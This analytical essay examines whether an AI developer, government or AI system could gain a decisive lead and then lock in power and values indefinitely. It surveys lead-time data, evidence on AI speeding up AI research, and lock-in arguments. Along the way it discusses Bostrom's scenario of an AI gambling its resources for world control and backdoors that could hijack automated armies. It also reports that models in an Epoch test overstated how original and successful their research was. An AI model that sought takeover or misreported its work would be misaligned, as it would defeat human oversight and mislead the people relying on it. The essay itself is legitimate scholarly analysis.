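Davidson is unconvinced by most objections to the idea that a leader in AI could outgrow the rest of the world, but takes seriously the objection that followers can copy what the leader has to discover. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly by adopting existing technology. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the last 25 years as a "great convergence" between rich and developing countries, though it forecasts a new wave of economic change from AI.

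AI developers copy each other too. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by using and improving on American training techniques. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph of the model's performance against the computation it used while answering. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such models much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also train their own models on the output of any model a company sells access to, and they can take apart any robots it sells.

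AI companies would have strong reasons to keep selling abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American AI company could earn a great deal by having its AI show German workers how to build robots in German factories. Those robots could then build the next generation in Germany. A government could ban such sales, but its companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors. Davidson therefore concludes that a country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

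Theft might become harder, however. Spies today can recruit or bribe a laboratory's researchers. If AI systems did all the research, few people would have secrets to sell, and a company with much better AI might also be much better at keeping hackers out. This would protect a leader that kept its technology to itself, but not technology that a leader chose to sell.

Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. These open-weight models make a large lead in software difficult to keep. But running a model takes chips, so a party with more chips can get much more work out of the same model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a rough guess from the forecaster Peter Wildeford that AI companies use about 10,000 times as much computation to run their models as members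 of the public do.

Hardware can help or hinder a leader. If the leader controls the supply of chips, followers can't catch up just by copying its software. But if its own progress depends on building chip factories, it can't go from human-level AI to superintelligence in a few days, so rivals have time to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect research to speed up less in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, than in fields like mathematics. Cyberweapons would presumably come quickly, since a model can write software and test it immediately, but a reliable defence against nuclear missiles would need physical trials.

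Adoption could take longer than invention. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that great powers have risen more by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, throughout their economies than by inventing them first. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. If they are right, a lead of a few months in building models would matter much less than differences in how well countries use them.

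That is a good reason to doubt that a country would quickly outgrow the world by selling chatbots to its businesses, but it is a weaker objection to Bostrom's argument. A sufficiently capable AI could do much of the work of adoption itself, for example by redesigning a factory and training its staff. And a government that wanted to disable its rivals' weapons with cyberattacks would need only one competent agency to adopt the technology, not the whole economy.

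A government that believed a rival would soon be able to dominate it could also act first, by hacking or bombing the rival's data centres or cutting off its supplies. Davidson deliberately leaves military intervention out of the analysis. Public opposition could also interfere. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios in which AI progresses without organised resistance, and argues that merely expecting very advanced AI could cause major social conflict before it arrives. In those scenarios humans lose control gradually, but the criticism seems to apply at least as well to a race that everyone can see coming.

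Sabotage can also help the leader. If a leader one month from the blow-up date delayed its follower by another six months, its advantage would rise from a factor of 7 to a factor of 13.

### The American nuclear monopoly

A leader who could dominate the world might still choose not to. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not try to conquer the Soviet Union or use force to stop it from building a bomb.

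Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, which summarises Bostrom's chapter on the subject, names the mathematician John von Neumann and, at times, the philosopher Bertrand Russell as supporters of preventive nuclear war. They wanted the United States to turn its lead in nuclear weapons into dominance by building up its arsenal, threatening the Soviet Union and, if necessary, attacking it before it could build its own bomb.

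In 1946 the American government proposed a gentler approach, the Baruch Plan. The United States would have handed its nuclear capacity to an international agency under the United Nations, and the permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their veto on nuclear matters. Stalin saw that countries aligned with the United States could easily outvote the Soviet Union, and the plan collapsed. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, built with help from spies inside the American bomb project.

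Bostrom thinks an AI system might use an advantage that the American government did not. Governments, like most people, are reluctant to stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. An AI system might instead value resources in proportion to their amount. If such a system controlled 10% of the world's resources, it would gamble them all on a 30% chance of controlling everything, because the gamble would triple its holdings on average. A government would probably care more about the 70% chance of losing everything.

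Governments also have to keep their own side together. If a coalition with 60% support strips the other 40% of power, its members have to wonder whether a faction among them will do the same to the rest. Davidson raises a similar worry about economic blocs. If 51 of 100 equally rich people band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. Bostrom expects a single AI system with unified goals not to have this problem.

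There was also a moral objection to bombing 20 Soviet cities, since it would have killed an enormous number of people, and the American public might not have supported it. A superintelligence might find a way to disarm every other country without killing anyone.

These reasons don't all depend on an AI being in charge. A human government would also find it easier to use an advantage if nobody had to die, and if it could rely on obedient machines instead of soldiers and officials who might refuse. The point about risk is more specific to AI, and weaker, because it assumes the system cares about resources without limit. An AI system's attitude to risk would depend on how its developers trained it, and a cautious one might prefer a secure share of the world to a gamble for all of it. A developer would also run many copies of a system, and the copies would have to agree on what they wanted before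 they could act as one.

It also isn't clear that the United States had a decisive advantage to give up. It had only a few bombs at first. The Soviet Union had recovered from losing a large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of several cities might not have made it surrender. American leaders may have held back partly because an attack might have failed. If so, the episode is weak evidence of what they would have done if victory had been certain and bloodless.

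The Spanish conquests in the Americas are a less reassuring precedent. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each set out with a few hundred men and brought down an empire of millions. They had superior weapons, but epidemics also killed many of their opponents, and large numbers of local people joined them against unpopular rulers. An AI system, or a government advised by one, could also look for allies, so its own forces might not need to outmatch everyone else's combined.

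### Lead times at the end of 2026

Judging by publicly available models, no AI developer is close to having an advantage of this kind. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored 169 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google had released in early September, scored 157. Comparing the two Gemini models exaggerates Google's progress, because Flash models are its smaller ones, but a nine-point gain in a few weeks still indicates that Google's three-point deficit is small.

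Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over the top of the index by November, with roughly equal scores. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested these two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

Open-weight models are further behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how much earlier a publicly available proprietary model had reached each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship models were between two and six months behind when they came out, including DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days. A Mozilla report, cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's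 open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, gives a similar figure.

The gap is larger in cybersecurity, which probably matters more for dominance than most other skills. Barry found that the leading open model, China's GLM-5.3, was about as good as the best proprietary models had been six to seven months earlier (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In July the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published a joint assessment of an earlier Kimi model (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One of its tests, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models (*China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

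A lag in days can give a quite different impression from a gap in scores. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind at release on Raschka's general measure, yet it scored less than half as much as its American rivals at cyberattacks. The choice of tests matters too. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging all models by one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of a particular period. For example, once the best models get nearly everything right on an old test, a weaker model can look level with them because there is almost no room left to score higher.

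These comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. Raschka notes that the leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The true lag behind the best models in existence could be longer, and nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Bostrom's scenario needs AI that can do AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports Epoch AI's attempt to test directly whether models can do this. Epoch chose a training technique that people had recently invented, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch asked two models that had never seen the paper on this technique, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method that worked as well. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor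 time for experiments and no internet access.

Neither model came close to matching the human method. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch allowed for the extra time it took to run. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method gave no useful improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which made their methods look better by luck, and their write-ups overstated how original and successful the results were. Two newer models failed to match the paper's results even though they had probably seen it in training, which suggests that models struggle both to come up with research ideas and to carry them out well.

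Other tests suggest the same. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), agents tried to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' human authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both pieces of research. In November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, published an update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one of the update's tasks that call for judgement, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

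However, AI can greatly speed up research without being able to do all of it. With access to internal data, METR also examined how much AI was helping at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the speed-up from increasing.

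Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence was also open to more than one interpretation. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". So at least one leading company thinks its knowledge of how to speed up research is worth protecting, and that rivals don't yet have all of it.

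Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, reached a similar figure by a different method. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Writing code is only part of research, so research output must have risen by less. Kwa used standard economic models of how different kinds of work combine, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher gets done. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful for machine-written code. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

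The two kinds of evidence are compatible. Engineering takes up much of a researcher's time, and AI now does a lot of it, while people still supply most of the ideas and decide which results to believe. Progress can then double but can't keep accelerating, because the human part of the work eventually limits its speed. Bostrom's fast takeoff would require AI to take over that part as well. Owen and Bye say that AI is far from automating research, but that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

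Whether faster research lengthens a lead depends mainly on whether followers speed up too. Suppose a follower is three months behind and gets no help from AI, while the leader works at twice the follower's pace for a year. Measured at the old pace, the leader makes 24 months of progress and the follower makes 12, so the gap grows from three months to 15. This case is extreme because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models of similar quality to do research with, and anyone with enough chips can use open-weight models that are only a few months older.

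If followers get equally good research tools three months after the leader, the lag stays at three months, and the growth curve again determines whether the ratio of their capabilities widens. With hyperbolic growth, a leader one month from the date when the curve goes to infinity would be four times as capable as a follower three months behind. If chip shortages or slow experiments kept growth exponential, the ratio would stay constant.

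Today's lags are also short partly because companies sell access to their best models soon after building them, and their researchers publish papers and change jobs. Once AI did most of the research, a company might gain more by using its best model to build the next one than by selling it. Competitors could then no longer learn from its output or hire away the people who knew how it worked. Comparisons between public models would miss this lead, because the company would not have released its best model.

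## Whether a dominant power could stay in place indefinitely

If a company, a government or an AI system turned its lead into dominance over everyone else, it would have no outside rival, unlike any empire in history. It could fall only from other causes, such as a mutiny, a botched succession, a revolt, a disaster or mismanagement.

*AGI and Lock-in* makes the fullest case that a dominant institution could survive all of these. Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution wants to keep its power and can produce any number of AI systems that share its goals and keep sharing them. Whether AI can stay loyal indefinitely is a separate, hard question. But if it can, most of the things that ended past regimes become much less dangerous.

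### Machines in place of supporters

Dictators need soldiers to fire when ordered, officials to collect taxes, and engineers to keep the power stations running. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that these supporters can abandon or overthrow a leader who displeases them. If AI systems did the same work and always followed orders, the leader would no longer have to keep those people happy.

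That would remove what may be the most common cause of dictators' downfall. Sandberg described his model of dictators' careers to Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*. In his data, the average dictator holds power for about 12 years. The risk of losing it is high at first, falls as the dictator gets rid of competitors, and later slowly rises again, partly because of ageing. Relatively few die at home in bed. Most lose power to people around them, many of whom would like the job.

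People outside the inner circle would lose influence too. A general strike threatens a government because trains stop and shops run out of food. If machines ran the trains and the farms, a strike would achieve little, and opponents would have to attack the institution directly. Finnveden and colleagues also see no obvious limit to how large such an institution could grow, since the Chinese state already administers close to a fifth of the world's population with human officials.

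However, human soldiers, though unreliable, also make a regime harder to overthrow, because a conspirator has to win over many officers, any of whom might report the plot. An automated army could change hands all at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse list several ways this might happen, including software backdoors and instructions secretly added by an insider. They add that a cyberattack, unlike a bombing raid, can give the attacker control of the weapons. A ruler who replaces soldiers with machines therefore swaps the risk of mutiny for the risk of hijacking, and nobody yet knows which is larger.

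### Succession

In a post on Econlib (2005), Caplan calls succession the key to how long a totalitarian state lasts. While freer countries exist, such a state can keep up with them only by letting its future leaders learn about the outside world, and what they learn may destroy their faith in the system. Caplan concludes that the main technological danger is anything that helps solve the succession problem, and the main political danger is movement towards world government. A dominant power whose ruler never aged would combine both dangers.

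Regimes usually survive the death of a dictator. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87% of cases the regime stayed intact through the following year, according to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016). Coups occurred in only 6% of cases in the year of the death, compared with 32% when autocrats left in other ways, according to Good Authority. A researcher interviewed by Meduza (2023) put the survival rate at about 80% for personalist dictatorships, in which one leader holds most of the power. So the threat from succession is partly that the regime's goals will change, as Caplan argued about the Soviet Union and China, and only sometimes that the regime will fall.

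A modest risk adds up if a regime faces it repeatedly. A regime with a 13% chance of falling at each ruler's death has about a 25% chance of surviving ten successions. If each ruler lasted 20 years, ten successions would take two centuries.

Advances in medicine might end ageing, and an AI system would not age at all. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill imagines that Stalin could upload his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or train an AI that closely imitated him. He could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Finnveden and colleagues see a problem with using copies of human minds, because people partly care about themselves. Each copy of Stalin might want to be the one in charge, and the original Stalin did not readily share power with rivals. An AI system designed for the purpose might lack this self-interest.

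Ending ageing and replacing supporters with loyal machines would each prolong a dictator's rule more in combination than alone. The typical dictator in the earlier example lasts 12.5 years on average, or about 17 without ageing. If loyal machines removed nine tenths of the 6% annual risk of overthrow, the average would rise to about 38 years with ageing and about 167 without it. Sandberg's estimate that ending ageing would give dictators only four more years is therefore a poor guide to a world with both technologies.

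### The cost of watching everyone

Rebels could still try to build weapons in secret. Finnveden and colleagues think the institution could afford to stop them even by the crude method of assigning one human-level AI to watch each person all the time. When they wrote, renting eight A100 chips, a common type for AI work, cost about $10 an hour. Together these chips probably do at least as much computation as a human brain.

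At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year. Watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion, several times current world output. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. The annual cost would drop to about $2.3 trillion after ten years at the fastest rate, or to $3.2 trillion after 30 years at the slowest. Either sum is only 2% or 3% of current world output, and AGI would probably make the world much richer.

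These sums leave out cameras and other sensors, and the institution would have to build a huge number of chips. Still, the cost doesn't look prohibitive for a government that controls most of the world's economy.

AI systems would be harder to watch than people, because an overseer may not understand what a much more capable system is doing, or why. The institution might therefore have to keep the most advanced AI for itself and forbid anyone from building anything better.

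A dominant power might not need to watch everyone closely. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it would mainly have to control who can build very destructive weapons or a rival military, and who can leave for parts of space it doesn't yet govern. It might also have to suppress some ideas, but they think this is less likely, because public opinion can't topple a government whose essential workers are all loyal machines. A dominant institution also doesn't have to be a tyranny, since it could prevent revolutions and still let people change its policies by voting.

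In the forum post *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?*, a self-described evolutionary psychologist doubts that such a state could last forever. Over thousands of generations, people with traits that helped them resist would leave more descendants, making the population harder to control. A regime whose values and methods stayed fixed would be a "sitting duck", and if they adapted, the original regime would no longer be permanent.

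Commenters replied that large animals have controlled their own cells for hundreds of millions of years, though cancer is a kind of rebellion, and that AI could change much faster than people evolve. The dilemma also assumes that a ruler can't adapt its methods without changing its aims, but governments routinely change their methods and keep the same aims. A tax office that replaces paper forms with a website still aims to collect taxes. Human evolution seems a weak threat to an institution that can update its surveillance software overnight. AI systems that copied and modified themselves would be a more serious threat, because they could change as fast as their overseers.

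### Disasters, hackers and aliens

An institution that runs on software can protect itself from accidents by keeping copies of everything it needs in many places. Suppose it has five complete copies at separate sites, each with a 1% chance of being destroyed in any year, and replaces any lost copy by the end of that year. If disasters strike the sites independently, the chance of losing all five in one year is 1 in 10 billion. Over a million years, the chance is about 1 in 10,000.

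Ord has estimated the chance that natural events will destroy humanity, or cause a collapse from which it never recovers, at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If that rate held, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving natural risks for a million years. Finnveden and colleagues expect an AI civilisation to do better. It wouldn't be vulnerable to pandemics. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by throwing up enough dust to block the sun for years, and machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared. In one or two billion years the changing sun will make Earth uninhabitable for complex life, so the institution would eventually have to move into space.

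Copies offer much less protection against anything that can damage all of them at once. If every police robot runs the same program, one flaw makes every robot vulnerable. Finnveden and colleagues say that cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about whether others could gain the means to destroy a dominant institution. They think some attacks might cause worldwide damage only if the world is centralised. The institution could run several independently written programs so that no single flaw affected them all, but it would then have to keep those programs from conflicting.

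The other exception they admit is an alien civilisation, which might already be more powerful than the institution when the two first met. They cite models in which that meeting is probably billions of years away, even on assumptions favourable to alien life. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson similarly expects competition from aliens in roughly a billion years and concludes that "forever just isn't at issue here". This is a fair correction to the word "forever". But a say over values that lasted even a million years, a thousandth of that time, would still be lasting, so aliens make little difference to whether first control brings one.

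Finnveden and colleagues call their arguments about storing information and fending off challengers solid, but they are less sure that AI would stay loyal. They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up economic growth and new technology. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. More cautiously, they say the arguments fairly robustly support at least a 20% probability that such a society is feasible.

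That 20% is about what somebody could build, not whether anybody will. Finnveden and colleagues say that almost nobody might want an institution with a goal its founders could never change. Whether a dominant power would try to stay in place depends on what its leaders want.

### Why rulers might entrench themselves

MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that some dominant powers would try to stay in place indefinitely, because people in power have so often tried to. Stalin's Great Terror killed around a million people as he purged the Communist Party and wider society of opposition. Hitler crushed opponents within his own party in the Night of the Long Knives, and the Khmer Rouge abolished religion in Cambodia.

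Any ruler, not only a tyrant, has a reason to stay in power, because future power helps them protect whatever they value. A liberal government might think it reckless to leave fascists a chance of taking over one day, and a fascist government would think the same about liberals. Longer lives would also strengthen selfish motives, since rulers could expect to enjoy their power for centuries. They would have AI advisers to tell them that staying in power that long was possible and how to do it.

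Rapid technological change could make even a ruler with modest aims seek much more stability. Finnveden and colleagues observe that if AI speeds up the events that cause wars and shifts of power, people will live through many more of them. For example, an arrangement as durable as the average ancient empire, with a 1 in 298 chance of ending each year, has about an 85% chance of lasting 50 years. If those events came ten times as often, the chance would fall to about 19%. A ruler would have to remove nine tenths of the risk to restore the 85% chance.

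Much of the equipment for keeping a dominant power in place would have other uses. Surveillance could catch terrorists making biological weapons, and most people might welcome it for that reason. Once a government had paid for it, further stability might cost little. Finnveden and colleagues add that an extremely rich society could buy stability without making anyone noticeably poorer.

A dominant power might also have reasons not to freeze society. Elected leaders today generally try to improve people's lives, which freezing society would hinder. A leader might also fear that a system nobody could change would one day harm them or their family. But a single ruler with uncontested power would have fewer people to persuade than any leader has had so far, so public reluctance might not matter much.

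### Lock-in escape velocity

A government might stay in power indefinitely without planning that far ahead at the start. MacAskill suggests that it might begin by making itself very likely to survive for 10 years. It could use those years to find ways to become very likely to survive another 20, and use those 20 to prepare for the next 40. If it keeps extending its expected life faster than time passes, it has reached what he calls "lock-in escape velocity".

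The institution could entrench itself more easily if it did so gradually rather than all at once. As Finnveden and colleagues explain, it could spread the effort over time and improve its technology as it went along. It wouldn't have to know at the start which values it wanted to preserve. A group of rulers could first secure their own position and settle the rest over several centuries.

The idea is easy to test with invented numbers. Suppose each term is twice as long as the one before and has a 10% chance of ending in failure. The chance of surviving n terms is

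0.9^n,

and the time that has passed by then is

10 × (2^n − 1) years.

The government has about a 12% chance of still being in power after 20 terms, which last about 10 million years in total. If every term lasted only 10 years, it would have the same chance after 200 years. The last column of the table shows what happens if the risk of failure also halves with each term, from 10% to 5%, then 2.5% and so on.

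| Terms survived | Time passed, 10-year terms | Time passed, doubling terms | Chance of survival, 10% risk each term | Chance of survival, risk halves each term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 50 years | 310 years | 59% | 82% |
| 10 | 100 years | about 10,000 years | 35% | 81% |
| 20 | 200 years | about 10 million years | 12% | 81% |

With a constant 10% risk of falling each term, the government is certain to fall eventually, even if its terms keep doubling in length. But it has about a 17% chance of lasting more than a million years, because that takes only 17 terms. If the risk instead halves each term, the government has about an 81% chance of never falling. Most of the danger then comes in the first few decades, when opponents would have their best opportunity to stop it.

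The result depends heavily on the government's initial risk of falling. If that risk were 30% each term instead of 10%, the chance of surviving 17 terms would drop from 17% to about 0.2%. If the risk started at 30% and halved each term, the government would have about a 51% chance of never falling.

A more serious problem is that some risks might not shrink however hard the government works. It can study past coups and guard against new ones, but it can't prepare this way for a danger nobody has thought of. Suppose there is a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year that no precaution can remove. Then the government can't last more than 100,000 years on average, and its chance of reaching a million years is at most 1 in 22,000, however well it deals with everything else. MacAskill's mechanism makes it plausible that a dominant government could last much longer than any previous one, but it doesn't establish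 how low the risk would eventually go.

### Organisational rot

Escape velocity requires an institution to get better at surviving as it ages, but Hanson thinks that large systems tend to get worse. One of his examples in *Will World Government Rot?* is software. Programmers keep haphazardly adding features and adjusting a program to new hardware and customers, so parts that used to be separate come to depend on each other. Each further change then risks breaking something else, which makes the program harder to alter. Tidying up its structure helps only for a while, and programmers almost always end up discarding a large program and writing a new one.

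Hanson says legal codes also grow more complicated and harder to change until someone like the emperor Justinian simplifies them. Industries with many competing firms keep innovating, much more than industries with very few. Empires rise and fall. He asks whether global governance is more like a competitive industry, which renews itself, or a single firm or program, which decays.

A dominant institution would look a lot like a single firm without competitors. If its risk of collapse rose with age, even slowly, it would not last long. Suppose the risk began at only 1% per decade. If the risk stayed there, the institution would have even odds of lasting about 690 years. If the risk instead grew by a tenth every decade, that figure would fall to about 215 years.

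But decay doesn't always lead to collapse. Hanson himself cites research showing that older firms grow more slowly but are no more likely to die in a given year. A badly run firm usually goes under because a better one takes its customers, and a dominant institution has no such competitor. It could be wasteful, slow and stupid for a very long time and still be far stronger than anyone who wanted to replace it. Decay in its security software would be more dangerous, because a tangled program is harder to repair when somebody finds a flaw.

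An institution could also slow the decay by preventing change. Programs become tangled largely because people keep altering them to suit new circumstances. If the institution halted technological progress, as Finnveden and colleagues think it could, it would have less need to alter anything. It would then survive, but it would give up most of what a better-run civilisation might have achieved. It would also have to resume progress at some point, because it would need better technology to leave Earth before the sun made the planet uninhabitable.

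Another kind of decay affects rulers who are too secure. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) describes a spiral in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. Repression protects a ruler temporarily but gives them more to lose if they fall, so they choose subordinates for loyalty over competence. Less competent subordinates lead to worse decisions, and nobody can stop the ruler even when someone lower down knows better. The paper's examples are Mao's Great Leap Forward and Pol Pot's collectivisation drive.

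Loyal AI would break one link in this chain by giving a ruler advisers who were both loyal and competent. MacAskill expects advanced AI to make rulers much less likely to lose power through a simple mistake. But an adviser that always obeys can't overrule a ruler who refuses to listen. Part of Mao's problem was that officials were afraid to tell him the truth. An AI system might not be afraid, but a ruler could still order it to stop reporting bad news. An institution that let its AI systems refuse disastrous orders would make fewer mistakes, but its ruler would no longer have the final say.

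### How likely a permanent order is

Writing on Cold Takes, Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case that this could be the most important century in history. He calls his own earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says he is far from confident in his reasoning. He thinks technology could greatly reduce the effects of death, generational change, natural disasters and governments' poor knowledge of what goes on in their own countries. He is less sure that it would end competition between societies, since governments could still attack each other. That doubt is mainly about whether one power would come to dominate, because a dominant power would already have ended that competition.

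Karnofsky also suggests that lock-in becomes more likely over time, because a society that doesn't want it keeps getting chances to change its mind. This holds if the chance of choosing lock-in stays roughly the same each century, but an open society could work to lower it. If the chance were 10% in the first century and halved every century after that, the society would have an 81% chance of never choosing lock-in, the same as the entrenched government's chance of never falling in the earlier example.

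Few people have put a number on the chance that a permanent order will arise. In a post on Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last a thousand years or more. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, using a calculation described there as highly simplified. Neither figure is an estimate of how likely a dominant institution is to last, because both also depend on whether a totalitarian order arises at all, and both leave out a dominant democracy that locked in its constitution. Someone could therefore accept both figures and still think that a dominant power would be very hard to remove.

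Efforts to prevent lock-in might cause it. MacAskill has proposed a "long reflection", a period of perhaps many centuries in which humanity debates its values before doing anything irreversible. He has also proposed rules to stop any one country from growing too large. He admits the paradox that the world would have to lock in some institutions to keep its other options open. Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that any body strong enough to enforce such rules could impose its values on everyone. He expects values to converge much faster under central regulation than under competition, and thinks MacAskill overlooks this danger in his proposals.

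This is in tension with another of Hanson's objections. He argues that MacAskill's only account of one power taking over the world is Bostrom's, in which an AI system improves itself extremely fast, and he finds such a sudden jump implausible. But the main claim made by Finnveden and colleagues doesn't depend on a jump. They ask what would happen if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution and gave it the means to defend itself. Hanson describes much the same route when he worries about global regulators.

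To stop anyone from secretly building a dangerous AI system, an international agency would need inspectors in every country, access to every large data centre, and enough force to shut one down against its owner's wishes. A dominant institution would need many of the same powers to keep itself in place. The agency's founders could give it a fixed term or make it answer to many governments, as people have tried to do with armies and central banks. But anyone who captured the agency would already have many of the powers needed to stay dominant.

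## Whether an institution run by AI would keep its original values

A government could stay in power for a million years and still end up pursuing goals its founders would have hated. Even if its AI systems obeyed every order, the goals behind those orders might shift a little each century.

To preserve the institution's original values, its founders would have to store a record of them without errors, which engineers already know how to do. They would also have to ensure that AI systems kept applying the record as the founders would have wanted, in a world the founders never saw, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that.

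### Storing values without errors

A constitution or scripture records too little to settle new questions, so judges and priests have to fill the gaps. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a whole mind instead, such as a computer emulation of a founder's brain, or an AI system that had spent years questioning the founders about how their principles apply to awkward cases. Later officials could ask it about any new dilemma.

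Such a mind would be a very large computer file. The simplest way to protect a file is to keep several copies and trust the majority wherever they differ. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong about a given yes-or-no item (p = 0.01), and that errors in different copies are independent. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two copies are:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.03%.

With five copies, at least three have to be wrong:

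10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ ≈ 0.001%.

Each additional pair of copies cuts the error rate roughly thirtyfold. In a million items, five copies would leave about ten errors, and nine copies would have about a 1% chance of leaving even one.

Engineers have more efficient codes than this. For long messages, they can make the chance of error as small as they like by adding a fixed proportion of extra storage. Calculations need protection too, because small mistakes could build up over many steps. A computer can repeat each step on separate pieces of hardware and use the most common answer. The hardware needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even enormous calculations remain practical.

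All of this depends on errors being independent. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance that every copy makes the same mistake at once.

| Copies | Chance the majority is wrong, independent errors only | With a 0.1% chance of a shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.100% |

Adding copies beyond five makes almost no difference, because voting can't remove an error that all the voters share. If the shared error has a physical cause, such as a meteor hitting the data centre, the institution can keep its copies far apart. Shared errors are much harder to deal with when every copy works perfectly, because error correction only ensures that a program runs as written. If the program is a mind that changes its view after reading a certain argument, a thousand copies that read it will all vote for the new view.

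### When a goal's concepts stop fitting the world

AI systems that govern a changing world have to keep learning about it, and learning might change their values. People seem to hold their values as a mixture of intuitions, rules of thumb and habits of thought, with no clear boundary between values and beliefs. If AI systems hold their values in the same way, new experience could occasionally shift their goals.

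One kind of shift in values seems especially hard to prevent. A goal has to refer to things in the world, and an agent may discover that those things don't exist or aren't what it thought. De Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis.

Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that heat was a fluid, which they called caloric. A machine built at that time might have had the goal of keeping as much caloric as possible in a warehouse. After learning that caloric doesn't exist, it could have aimed instead for the highest temperature or the most thermal energy. These aims conflict, because a large tank of lukewarm water holds more thermal energy than a red-hot poker. The original goal gives no reason to choose one over the other.

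Political goals could have the same problem. Suppose the founders wanted every adult to have one vote, and people later learn to copy their minds. If each copy gets a vote, a rich candidate could win an election by making a million copies of themselves. If copies can't vote, the institution excludes beings who think and feel just as the original voter does. The founders never had to choose between universal suffrage and fair elections, so they may have had no view about which mattered more.

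Perfect storage doesn't help here, because the record doesn't contain an answer. A stored founder could think the question over and answer it, but that would be a new decision. The founders' say over the future would then depend partly on how somebody explained the question to the stored founder.

### Safeguards and their price

*AGI and Lock-in* proposes ways for an institution to keep its values even if the values of some of its AI systems drift.

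The institution could use the stored mind as a judge. When an unclear case came up, it would start a fresh copy, explain the case, get a ruling and shut the copy down. The copy would have no history, so only the briefing could change its values. The AI systems that did everyday work could serve the founders' values without fully understanding them, as long as they tried to do what the judge would say and asked it when they weren't sure.

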